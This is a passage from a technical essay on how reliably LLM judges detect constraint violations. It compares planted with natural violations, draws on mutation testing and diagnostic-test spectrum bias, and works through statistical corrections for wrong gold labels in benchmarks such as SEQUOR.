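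The judges' long lists of complaints help explain this. They raised about 11 issues for each undamaged expert diagram, and a judge that raises more issues has more chances to name the planted defect. The kill ratio doesn't penalise complaints that don't match the defect. The clinical study compares each faulty record with its original to keep long lists from raising a judge's score.

The two tests agreed on which judge was better in 11 of the 15 pairs. The correlation between the two scores was 0.624, which Delcourt and colleagues call moderate to strong. With only six judges, these results are weak evidence that one test predicts the other. Two unrelated rankings of six judges would agree on at least 11 pairs about 14% of the time, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.38 to 0.95.

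The study can't show whether the kill ratio measures error rates correctly. The annotators checked the issues that the judges raised but didn't look for defects that the judges had missed, so there is no detection rate for natural defects to compare with the overall kill ratio of 82.4%.

Even for planted defects, the 82.4% kill ratio is only approximate. On 209 verdicts that people had checked, 86% of the kills the matching model reported were real, and the model detected 95% of the real kills. If those rates held throughout, the true kill ratio would be about 75%. But the ratio may also understate a judge's performance, because a good judge might rightly ignore a mutant whose change does little harm. Delcourt and colleagues found 10 such mutants among the 79 difficult cases they inspected.

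### Missing parts and foreign parts

The kill ratio also varied a great deal with the type of defect. The examples here are invented, for the clinic's diagram:

| Planted defect | Example | Kill ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute removed | Appointments have no date | 62.3% |
| Class removed | There is no class for doctors | 72.6% |
| Relationship removed | Nothing links patients to appointments | 72.8% |
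| Relationship reversed | Patients treat doctors | 76.3% |
| Plausible class added without support in the description | Receptionist | 76.5% |
| Plausible attribute added without support | A patient's occupation | 77.2% |
| Irrelevant relationship added | Each doctor is linked to one other doctor | 77.5% |
| Technical class added | Database connection | 86.6% |
| Technical attribute added | A cache setting for each patient | 92.6% |
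| Class from another field added | Aircraft | 95.8% |
| Attribute from another field added | A doctor's wingspan | 97.8% |

The 11 figures average about 81%, slightly less than the published overall ratio, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

As with the clinical faults, the overall score depends on the mix of planted defects, because these judges catch 69% of missing parts and 97% of foreign parts. Delcourt and colleagues warn that the foreign parts can make a judge look stronger than it is, and suggest scoring them separately as a check of basic ability.

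A model told to violate a constraint probably produces obvious violations, like an aircraft in a clinic, more often than subtle ones, like an appointment without a date. SEQUOR's four judges performed almost the same on obvious violations, so a test made of such violations may not even rank judges well.

### Mutants and real bugs in software

In software testing, a mutant is a copy of a program with one small change, such as a deleted line or a different arithmetic sign. A set of tests has a mutation score, which is the share of mutants it catches. This score is useful only if tests that catch mutants also catch real bugs.

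Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, tested whether mutants can stand in for real bugs, using five open-source Java programs with 321,000 lines of code. They searched the programs' histories for changes that fixed a bug. Of 1,179 candidates, they kept 357 in which they could reproduce the bug and separate its fix from unrelated changes. For each bug, they built pairs of test suites that differed by a single test; one suite caught the bug and the other missed it. If mutants are good substitutes, the test that catches the real bug should also catch some mutants that the other tests miss.

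The added test caught new mutants for 73% of the bugs. This was partly because some added tests ran more of the program, and a test that reaches new code will usually catch new mutants whether or not it is well designed. The rate was 94% when the added test reached new code and 59% when it didn't.

For the other 95 bugs (27%), the added test caught no new mutants. Just and colleagues examined each one and concluded that stronger or additional mutation operators could cover 32 of them. They saw no suitable operator for the remaining 63, more than one in six of all the bugs. Most of those 63 came from a wrong algorithm, which the developers had to modify or rewrite. Others came from code that shouldn't have been there, and a small edit to a correct program doesn't produce either kind of fault.

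If a model misreads a daily calorie limit as a limit per meal, the mistake affects the whole meal plan. A tester who changes one number in a good plan will never produce that answer, and a judge's catching the changed number is only weak evidence that it would notice the misreading.

Mutants did better at ranking test suites. The team also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and found 194 bugs that some suites caught and others missed. For 182 of these, the suites that caught the bug killed significantly more mutants, even when the comparison covered only code that both suites ran. In individual comparisons, though, the suite that caught the bug had the better mutation score only 66% to 81% of the time on average, depending on the program.

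Just and colleagues explicitly decline to interpret the absolute scores because they did not remove mutants that behave exactly like the original program, which no test can catch.

An earlier study by Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) does support the stronger claim. They concluded that mutants are similar to real faults. According to Just and colleagues, they found no practically important difference between the shares of mutants and real faults that tests caught. All 38 real faults came from one C program of about 6,000 lines. Namin and Kakarla later repeated the work with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation for that program.

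Andrews and colleagues also found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. A test on planted faults can therefore make a detector look worse than it is. Whether it makes the detector look worse or better depends on who plants the faults and how hard they try to hide them.

Researchers are now applying mutation testing to AI agents. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) cite the link that older studies found between mutants and real faults. Their results also show how much an absolute score depends on what counts as detection. The best of their three ordinary test suites scored 0.717 when any change in how the agents worked together counted, but 0.559 when only a forbidden tool call did.

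### Clear cases and healthy controls

Medicine has studied the problem for longer. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why many diagnostic tests proved valueless after an optimistic start. One reason was that researchers had tried them on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. Another was that the people who interpreted the test hadn't worked independently of those who established the true diagnosis. Auditors who see a label before they read the answer create a similar problem.

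Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why a test's measured accuracy depends on the range of patients studied. Many diseases are a matter of degree, and doctors diagnose them when a measure such as blood sugar crosses a threshold. Every test has some error, and a small error changes the result only for people near the threshold. A study that recruits the clearly ill and the clearly healthy includes few such people, so the test makes few mistakes.

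They give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. In one study, the patients with infections come from an ear, nose and throat clinic and the controls from an orthopaedic clinic. The test detects 97% of infections and correctly clears 97% of controls. In the general population, it detects 72% of infections and correctly clears 92% of uninfected people. If 10% of the population is infected, a positive result means a 50% chance of infection, whereas the clinic figures would imply 78%.

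The size of the effect in real studies is less certain. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021), a review of sources of bias, describes the patients in such studies as "the sickest of the sick" and the controls as the "healthiest of the healthy". It cites an analysis of 184 studies in which this kind of design overestimated performance threefold. That figure doesn't mean three times the accuracy. It refers to the *diagnostic odds ratio*, which in the terms used for judges is

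DOR = [(1 − *a*) / *a*] × [(1 − *r*) / *r*],

where *a* is the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate. A judge that gets both kinds of answer wrong 10% of the time has a DOR of 9 × 9 = 81. Multiplying that by three makes it look like a judge that gets both wrong 6% of the time. The 95% interval for the inflation ran from 2.0 to 4.5, which corresponds to apparent error rates from 7.3% down to 5.0%.

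A later analysis of 487 studies estimated the inflation at a factor of 4.9, but the interval ran from 0.6 to 37. Across that interval, the apparent error rate in the same example would range from 12.5% down to 1.8%. Only five of the studies compared severe cases with healthy controls, and those five covered just two tests. The overestimate was very large for a laboratory test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol.

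Two recent reviews found no inflation. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) excluded four studies whose controls were not suspected of having the disease. The remaining five gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, which the review reported as not materially different from the results for the full set. With so few studies, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 59% to 92%, so the review could have missed a moderate effect.

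*Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* (2026) reviews AI systems that look for dying bone in the hip. The pooled diagnostic odds ratio was 111 in eight studies with healthy controls and 423 in four studies whose controls had other diseases, which is the reverse of the expected result. The intervals don't overlap. The two groups of studies may have differed in other ways, such as the quality of the AI systems, but easy controls don't guarantee a higher score.

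### How far opposite prompts resemble this

*Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies* (Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues, 2016) describes the two-gate design, in which people with a disease and people without it come from separate populations. Researchers mainly use it to evaluate a new test for the first time. Hyde and colleagues had to use it to study hearing screening in schools because very few children have a hearing impairment. Generating answers with opposite prompts is also a two-gate design, since one instruction produces all the violating answers and another produces all the satisfying ones. Testers choose it because natural violations are also rare.

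The violating half of such a test probably contains the most obvious violations, much like a diagnostic study that recruits only the sickest patients. The satisfying half, unlike that study's healthy controls, includes hard cases near the threshold. A generator told to obey a 100-word limit has the same task as any model given that limit by a user, and its answer may well have 98 words, or 104. If the test overstates a judge's performance, it should therefore do so mainly by understating the false acceptance rate.

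SEQUOR's two halves also use the same tasks and constraints. This avoids a weakness of the infection example, in which patients and controls came to the hospital with different complaints.

The severity of a violation matters less for some constraints than for others. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that a test's error rates can stay constant when a disease is truly either present or absent, provided that mistakes are equally likely for everyone. Similarly, a rule that an answer must end with "Thank you for asking" is either met or broken, so a planted violation may be about as hard to spot as a natural one. Snarkiness comes in degrees, so an answer written to violate a constraint on it is likely to be an unusually clear case.

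The comparison with medicine is limited because an answer that breaks a rule on purpose may have nothing else in common with one that breaks it by accident, whereas mild and advanced diabetes are the same disease at different severities. Unlike a doctor, however, a tester can ask for mild violations.

The medical figures are also too small to explain the gap between SEQUOR and IF-RewardBench. GLM-4.7's DOR in SEQUOR was roughly 65 times that of GLM-4.6 in IF-RewardBench, while the two medical analyses estimated a factor of 3 to 5. Either planted violations inflate a judge's DOR far more than severe cases inflate a medical test's, or most of the gap comes from other differences between the two benchmarks.

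### Inserted and natural bugs in ChatGPT's code

OpenAI made a more direct comparison two years ago, with models that are now obsolete. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads code and writes a critique of its faults. They tested it on two sets of bugs in code that ChatGPT had written:

- **Inserted bugs.** Contractors edited the code to add subtle bugs. They were asked to check that an existing critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this.
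- **Natural bugs.** ChatGPT had made these mistakes itself, and a person rating its answers had already pointed them out.

The inserted bugs were harder for people to find than the natural ones, and more severe on average. This agrees with the finding about hand-planted faults in software, and is the opposite of what one would expect from a generator that simply follows an order to fail. The natural bugs were easier to find partly because OpenAI collected only bugs that someone had already caught, which leaves out the ones people overlook.

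Contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred the models' critiques to those of human reviewers more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural bugs. On the paper's Elo scale, where a gap of zero means no preference, the models' lead falls from at least 240 points to about 90. CriticGPT also wrote more comprehensive critiques than ordinary ChatGPT on both sets.

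At least two things besides the bugs themselves could explain CriticGPT's wider margin on inserted bugs. Most of its training examples contained inserted bugs, so that test resembled its training. The human reviewers also found natural bugs easier, which would narrow its lead on those even if CriticGPT did equally well on both kinds. The results also measure preferences between critiques rather than the share of bugs each critic caught, so they support the claim about ranking but can't settle the one about error rates.

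McAleese and colleagues also checked whether the edits left traces by training models to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models struggled, but performance improved steadily with model size. Today's much larger judges might find such traces more easily.

A test comparing how judges do on planted and natural violations of everyday constraints could be small. If a judge misses 5% of planted violations and 20% of natural ones, about 75 of each would give a tester an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MCJudgeBench has 98 human-labelled natural violations, including partial ones. For each of these, a tester could have a generator write an answer to the same instruction that violates the same constraint, then have people check the new labels and run several judges on both sets. The results would show how much each judge's error rate differs between the two sets and whether the judges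 rank in the same order on both.

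## Calculating judge error when some gold labels are wrong

A judge's measured error rate on a gold set reflects both the judge's mistakes and mistakes in the labels. A tester who knows how many labels are wrong can largely separate the two with simple algebra. Nobody has reported how many of SEQUOR's labels are wrong, but the algebra still shows how far off its published scores could be.

### One acceptance rate, several explanations

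Suppose that a share *e* of the gold answers labelled "satisfies" actually violate their constraints. Let *s* be the share of truly satisfying answers that the judge accepts (one minus its false rejection rate), and let *a* be its false acceptance rate. The judge accepts a share *s* of the correctly labelled answers and a share *a* of the mislabelled ones, so altogether it accepts

(1 − *e*)*s* + *ea*.

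GPT-oss-120B accepted 88.3% of the SEQUOR answers labelled as satisfying and 0.7% of those labelled as violating. If every label is right, *s* is 88.3%. But if 10% of the "satisfying" labels are wrong, a judge with an *s* of 98% would also accept 88.3% of them, because 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 0.7% ≈ 88.3%.

The judge's results aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. The satisfying half gives one equation with three unknowns. The violating half adds a second equation but also a fourth unknown, the share of its labels that are wrong.

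The 0.7% may be too low a value for *a* in this formula, because it comes from violations written on purpose and judges probably miss accidental ones more often. If GPT-oss-120B accepts 40% of accidental violations, 17% of the "satisfying" labels would have to be wrong for *s* to be 98%.

The other judges' results narrow the range a little, because all four judges read the same answers. GLM-4.7 accepted 911 of the 1,000 "satisfying" answers. If it accepts mislabelled answers at the same 1.3% rate as answers in the violating half, at most 9% of these labels can be wrong, and *s* for GPT-oss-120B can be at most 97%. If 10% of the labels are wrong, GLM-4.7 must have accepted at least 11 of the 100 mislabelled answers, which is quite possible if they were near misses.

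In principle, three judges would be enough to estimate both the label errors and each judge's error rates from how often they agree. This requires their errors to be independent given the true label, but leading models tend to get the same items wrong.

Statistics calculated from a single judge's verdicts can't replace correct labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, calculated KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently the items in a test rank the people who take it. Here, 180 short answers to science questions took the place of people, and the items were the ten lines of a checklist. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5, which were wrong 4.7% of the time, and 0.5231 for the error-free labels. A tester with only the first number couldn't have known that the judge made any mistakes.

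### What it means to assume independence

A tester who knows the label error rate still has to estimate how the judge behaves on the wrongly labelled answers. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide whether an answer matches a reference answer, using labels from a larger model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5. Eleven people then labelled a random sample, and their 3,212 labels agreed with Nemotron's 97.5% of the time.

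To estimate how accurate a judge would be against human labels, they propose a correction. If *A* is the judge's measured accuracy and *w* the share of all labels that are wrong, its true accuracy is

(1 − 2*w*)*A* + *w*.

A yes-or-no judge is right when it agrees with a correct label or disagrees with a wrong one. The formula assumes that the judge agrees with wrong labels as often as with correct ones.

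That is a strong assumption, because the judge makes a mistake whenever it agrees with a wrong label. If 10% of SEQUOR's "satisfying" labels and none of its "violating" labels are wrong, *w* is 5%, and the formula lowers GPT-oss-120B's accuracy from 93.55% to 89.2%. This result assumes that the judge wrongly accepted about 94 of the 100 mislabelled answers.

One could instead assume that the judge's errors are independent of the label errors, so that it is as accurate on mislabelled answers as on any others. The measured accuracy then equals (1 − 2*w*) times the true accuracy, plus *w*, which gives a true accuracy of 98.4%. Both this assumption and the previous one could be described as "independence", but they move the estimate in opposite directions.

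A more general formula makes the choice explicit. If *c* is the share of wrong labels that the judge agrees with, its true accuracy is

*A* + *w*(1 − 2*c*).

| Share of mislabelled answers that GPT-oss-120B accepted (*c*) | Its true accuracy, if 5% of all labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.7%, as for violations written on purpose | 98.5% |
| 40% | 94.6% |
| 50% | 93.55%, the measured figure |
| 93.55%, as the *BERT-as-a-Judge* formula assumes | 89.2% |

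Wrong gold labels make a judge look less accurate than it is if the judge agrees with fewer than half of them, and more accurate if it agrees with more than half.

Neither version of independence is likely to hold for SEQUOR. A generator probably makes mistakes most often where they are easy to miss, and a judge may miss them too. That would put *c* well above 0.7%, though there is no particular reason to expect 94%.

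Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues say their assumption fits what they observed. It is more plausible for their own judge, which was trained on labels from the same model and may have learned that model's mistakes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the judge matched 98.5% of the labels, but people agreed with 96.4% of them. If the people were right, the judge must have agreed with more than half of the wrong labels, and its true accuracy is between 94.9% and 97.9%. The correction gives 95.0%.

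Their review of the 80 disagreements between people and the labelling model also suggests that errors are more common on difficult items. A third of the disagreements involved answers that could reasonably be judged either way. Another 22% involved long answers with several valid steps or partial answers, which led to mistakes by the labelling model and would probably lead to mistakes by other judges too. In another 19%, the person had misread something, so the human labels also contained errors.

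### Correcting a benchmark score

The first section gave the share of answers that a judge will accept as θ*s* + (1 − θ)*a*, where θ is the share that truly satisfy the constraint. If *p* is the share it actually accepted, solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for model judges. The correction's denominator is Youden's index, which measures how well a judge separates good answers from bad.

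Suppose a model scores 70% on a single constraint in SEQUOR. With the rates from the gold set, the corrected score is (0.70 − 0.007) / (0.883 − 0.007), or 79%. But if 10% of the "satisfying" labels are wrong and *s* is really 98%, the corrected score is 71%, so the first correction is eight points too high.

By the mixture formula, wrong labels in the satisfying half shrink the measured gap between the judge's two acceptance rates from *s* − *a* to (1 − *e*)(*s* − *a*). The correction divides by that gap, so it returns θ / (1 − *e*) instead of θ. With *e* at 10%, every corrected score is 1.11 times the true score, and a flawless model would get 111%.

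An impossible score of this kind is a useful warning, and correcting SEQUOR's results produces one. Gemma3-4B scored at least 93.5% on the first turn of the test that adds constraints every ten turns, and correcting that with the gold-set rates gives 106%. The 95% interval for 187 successes in 200 conversations has a lower end of 89.2%, and even that becomes 101% when corrected.

The judge's acceptance rate on any batch is a weighted average of its rates on good and bad answers. So unless it accepts bad answers more readily than good ones, it must have accepted at least 93.5% of the good answers in this batch, apart from sampling error. If it also accepted at least 93.5% of the good answers in the gold set, at least 5.6% of the "satisfying" labels there would be wrong. But this test's constraints went through an extra filter, which may have made them easier for the judge.

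A second SEQUOR test, which adds and replaces constraints at random, gives a weaker hint. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's score fell 13 points during the test and ended above 70%, so it started above 83%. If the judge accepted only 88.3% of good answers, a flawless model would score 78% on conversations that opened with two constraints. It could start above 83% only if about half or more of the conversations opened with a single constraint, and SEQUOR doesn't report how many did.

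### A narrow interval around the wrong number

Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty of a corrected score. Its variance is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₀ + θ²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *a*)²,

where *n* is the number of answers the judge scored, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of violating and satisfying gold answers. The first term reflects chance in the score itself, and the other two reflect chance in the judge's measured error rates.

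With SEQUOR's 1,000 gold answers of each kind and a very large number of scored answers, the corrected 79% has a 95% interval of about 77% to 81%. If a tenth of the "satisfying" labels were wrong, the correct figure would be 71%, which is outside that interval. Writing more gold answers in the same way would narrow the interval but not move it toward 71%, because the formula treats every gold label as correct.

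From the same formula, Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for dividing a gold set between the two labels to get the shortest interval. For a judge with GPT-oss-120B's measured rates and a score of 70%, about 1,800 of the 2,000 gold answers should be satisfying ones. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 11.7% of satisfying answers that the judge did not accept, and hardly any from the 0.7% of violating answers that it accepted. This split therefore draws nine-tenths of the gold set from the type of answer whose labels are less trustworthy.

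### Three constraints at once

The difference between the two explanations grows when an answer has to satisfy several constraints. If errors are independent, a perfect answer would pass three constraints 69% of the time with an *s* of 88.3%, and 94% of the time with an *s* of 98%.

Dividing a three-constraint score by those figures corrects it, except for the rare false acceptances. If the measured score were 60%, the share of answers that truly satisfied all three constraints would be 87% under the first explanation and 64% under the second. A developer would probably consider a model usable if it failed on one answer in eight, but not if it failed on more than one in three.

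If the judge tends to reject the same answers on every constraint, perhaps because they are long or oddly formatted, a perfect answer could pass up to 88% of the time even under the first explanation.

### When the judge's error rates change

Even with correct labels, the correction works only if the judge's error rates on the gold set also apply to the answers it scores. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the rates can differ if the length or style of an answer, or the type of prompt, affects the judge.

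For SEQUOR, the doubt is mainly about *a*. The following combinations all fit the 88.3% and 0.7% in the gold results:

| Good answers accepted (*s*) | Accidental violations accepted | Wrong "satisfying" labels needed | True rate behind a measured 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.3% | 0.7% | 0% | 79% |
| 98% | 0.7% | 10% | 71% |
| 98% | 20% | 12% | 64% |
| 98% | 40% | 17% | 52% |

The last row is plausible, since the best model judge in IF-RewardBench had an implied false acceptance rate of about 40% on natural violations. I'd guess the truth is somewhere in the middle rows. We can't tell from the gold set whether the correction should raise or lower the published score.

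The judge's error rates can also differ between the models it scores. Suppose two models each satisfy a constraint 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 98% of their good answers. One model's violations are blatant, and the judge accepts 0.7% of them. The other model's violations are subtle, and the judge accepts 30% of them. The judge then reports 78.5% for the first model and 84.4% for the second. Correcting both scores with the first model's error rates gives 80% and 86%, so the spurious gap remains.

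*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* measured such differences on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These are Youden's indices, with 95% intervals for the difference between the two models:

| Subject and judge | Gemma 3's answers | Qwen 2.5's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.25 to 0.02 |
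| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.14 to 0.08 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.46 to −0.13 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.51 to −0.19 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma 3 had written them. Mistral Large's index on those answers was so low that its interval included zero, the value for a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. In one comparison on the benchmark, using a single set of error rates for both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

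Weak judges make this worse because the correction divides by Youden's index. An error of one point in the reported score becomes 1.1 points after correction at SEQUOR's index of 0.876, and more than five points at an index of 0.18. In simulations where the judge's index was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting with shared error rates gave a worse comparison than leaving the scores uncorrected. The paper advises testers to report the index for each model and the difference between models, with intervals. Sharing error rates requires an interval for the difference that includes zero, but such an interval doesn't prove that sharing them is safe.

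A judge can also be too inaccurate to be worth correcting. Lee and colleagues compare two uses for a fixed number of human labels: measuring the judge's error rates, or estimating the model's score directly, without the judge. If the judge's two error rates are equal and above about 15%, the direct estimate is more precise however many answers the judge scores. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to beat the direct estimate.

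### Other ways to use human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* is an alternative correction that doesn't estimate the two error rates. It takes the judge's average score on all the answers and subtracts the judge's average error on a sample that people have labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, assuming that the labelled answers are a random sample of the ones being scored.

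A gold set written to order doesn't meet that condition. GPT-oss-120B accepted 44.5% of SEQUOR's gold answers, when 50% were written to satisfy the constraint, so its average error was −5.5 points. Adding 5.5 points to a measured 70% gives 75.5%. That would be wrong even if every label were right and the judge had the same error rates on the scored answers, because the gold set is half violations by design and the scored answers aren't. The Rogan–Gladen correction at least accounts for that difference.

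*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within intervals based on human labels. This reduces the variance when labels are scarce, but adds some bias if the intervals are wrong. If SEQUOR's gold labels were treated as human labels, the paper's standard 75% intervals would keep *s* between 87.1% and 89.4%. The method would then rule out an *s* of 98% before using any of the answers to be scored.

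The paper also notes that a judge is rarely equally reliable on all answers. A second version of the method groups the answers by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. Its mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than the strongest rival method's. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar approach that groups answers by length. For constraints, it would be natural to group answers by constraint type, such as numbers or tone, but each group needs its own correctly labelled answers, including some that satisfy their constraint and some that violate it.

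### Is GLM-4.7 really the better judge?

GLM-4.7 agreed with 94.85% of SEQUOR's gold labels and GPT-oss-120B with 93.55%, a difference of 1.3 points, or 26 answers in 2,000. If the judges had read separate sets of answers, the standard error of the difference would be 0.74 points. The difference would then be about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

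But the judges read the same answers, which makes the comparison more precise. The difference between their error counts depends only on the answers that one judge got right and the other got wrong. If there are *d* of those, the standard error of the difference is about √*d* answers. GLM-4.7 made 103 errors by the gold labels and GPT-oss-120B made 129, counting unreadable verdicts as errors. The more of these errors they share, the smaller *d* is.

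Clustering, by contrast, can increase the standard error. Almost all of the difference between the judges comes from the satisfying half, which has two answers for each constraint, one from each generator. If a judge misinterprets a constraint, it may get both answers wrong. At worst, the two answers count as only one observation, which multiplies the standard error by √2.

| Correlation between the judges' errors | Errors in common | *d* | Gap in standard errors, answers independent | Gap in standard errors, worst clustering |
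|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 218 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 132 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 72 | 88 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 are similar to those found between leading models on other tasks, so the gap is probably not just due to chance, though the clustering leaves some doubt. Canaverde and colleagues could settle this by publishing the verdicts.

Even a gap of five standard errors would show only that GLM-4.7 agrees with the labels more often. It accepted 28 more answers than GPT-oss-120B on the satisfying half and did slightly worse on the violating half. If an answer that GLM-4.7 accepted and GPT-oss-120B rejected was wrongly labeled "satisfying", correcting the label narrows the gap by two, because GLM-4.7 loses a point and GPT-oss-120B gains one. Correcting fourteen such labels, or 1.4% of the "satisfying" labels, would reverse the ranking. Choosing GPT-oss-120B for its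 efficiency may therefore not have reduced accuracy.

### Errors concentrated in a few criteria

Zhu's experiment shows how unevenly a judge's errors can be distributed, and wrong labels can't explain the result. Each science question had a checklist of ten facts, each written as a sentence. A program copied some of those sentences word for word into each answer and often replaced a missing one with a false or merely related statement. The label for each fact depended only on whether the program had included its sentence.

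Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the facts missing from the answers and rejected 0.1% of those present. For example, it accepted a fact about an expansion valve in an answer about how a refrigerator works that never mentioned a valve. This reverses the pattern in SEQUOR, so judges don't always err towards rejection when the labels come from how the answers were written. However, the task was closer to finding a sentence than to judging an answer, and Zhu notes that real checklists would probably produce more errors.

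The judge made 85 errors in 1,800 verdicts. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of those errors, and three of the 13 questions accounted for 46. The judge was wrong about 36% of the time on those five lines, compared with 3.5% on the rest. Leaving out the five lines would have made the measured error rate a quarter lower, and reusing them in a shorter checklist would have made it much higher.

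This clustering also makes the error rate less certain. If the 1,800 verdicts were independent, its 95% interval would be 3.8% to 5.8%. Zhu resampled whole questions instead and got 2.6% to 6.9%, about as wide as 380 independent verdicts would give. The interval also leaves out 30 answers for which the judge's output was unreadable, including every answer to two of the original 15 questions. Counting all of those verdicts as errors would raise the rate to 18.3%.

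SEQUOR's gold set has only two "satisfying" answers per constraint, too few to estimate an error rate for each one. But counting the constraints for which a judge rejected both answers would show whether its rejections cluster. If GPT-oss-120B's 115 rejections were spread at random, it would have rejected both answers for about seven of the 500 constraints, out of a possible 57. A count near seven would suggest scattered errors by the generators or the judge. A count of 40 would point to constraints that no answer can satisfy or that the judge misreads, and someone could read those 40 constraints in a few minutes.
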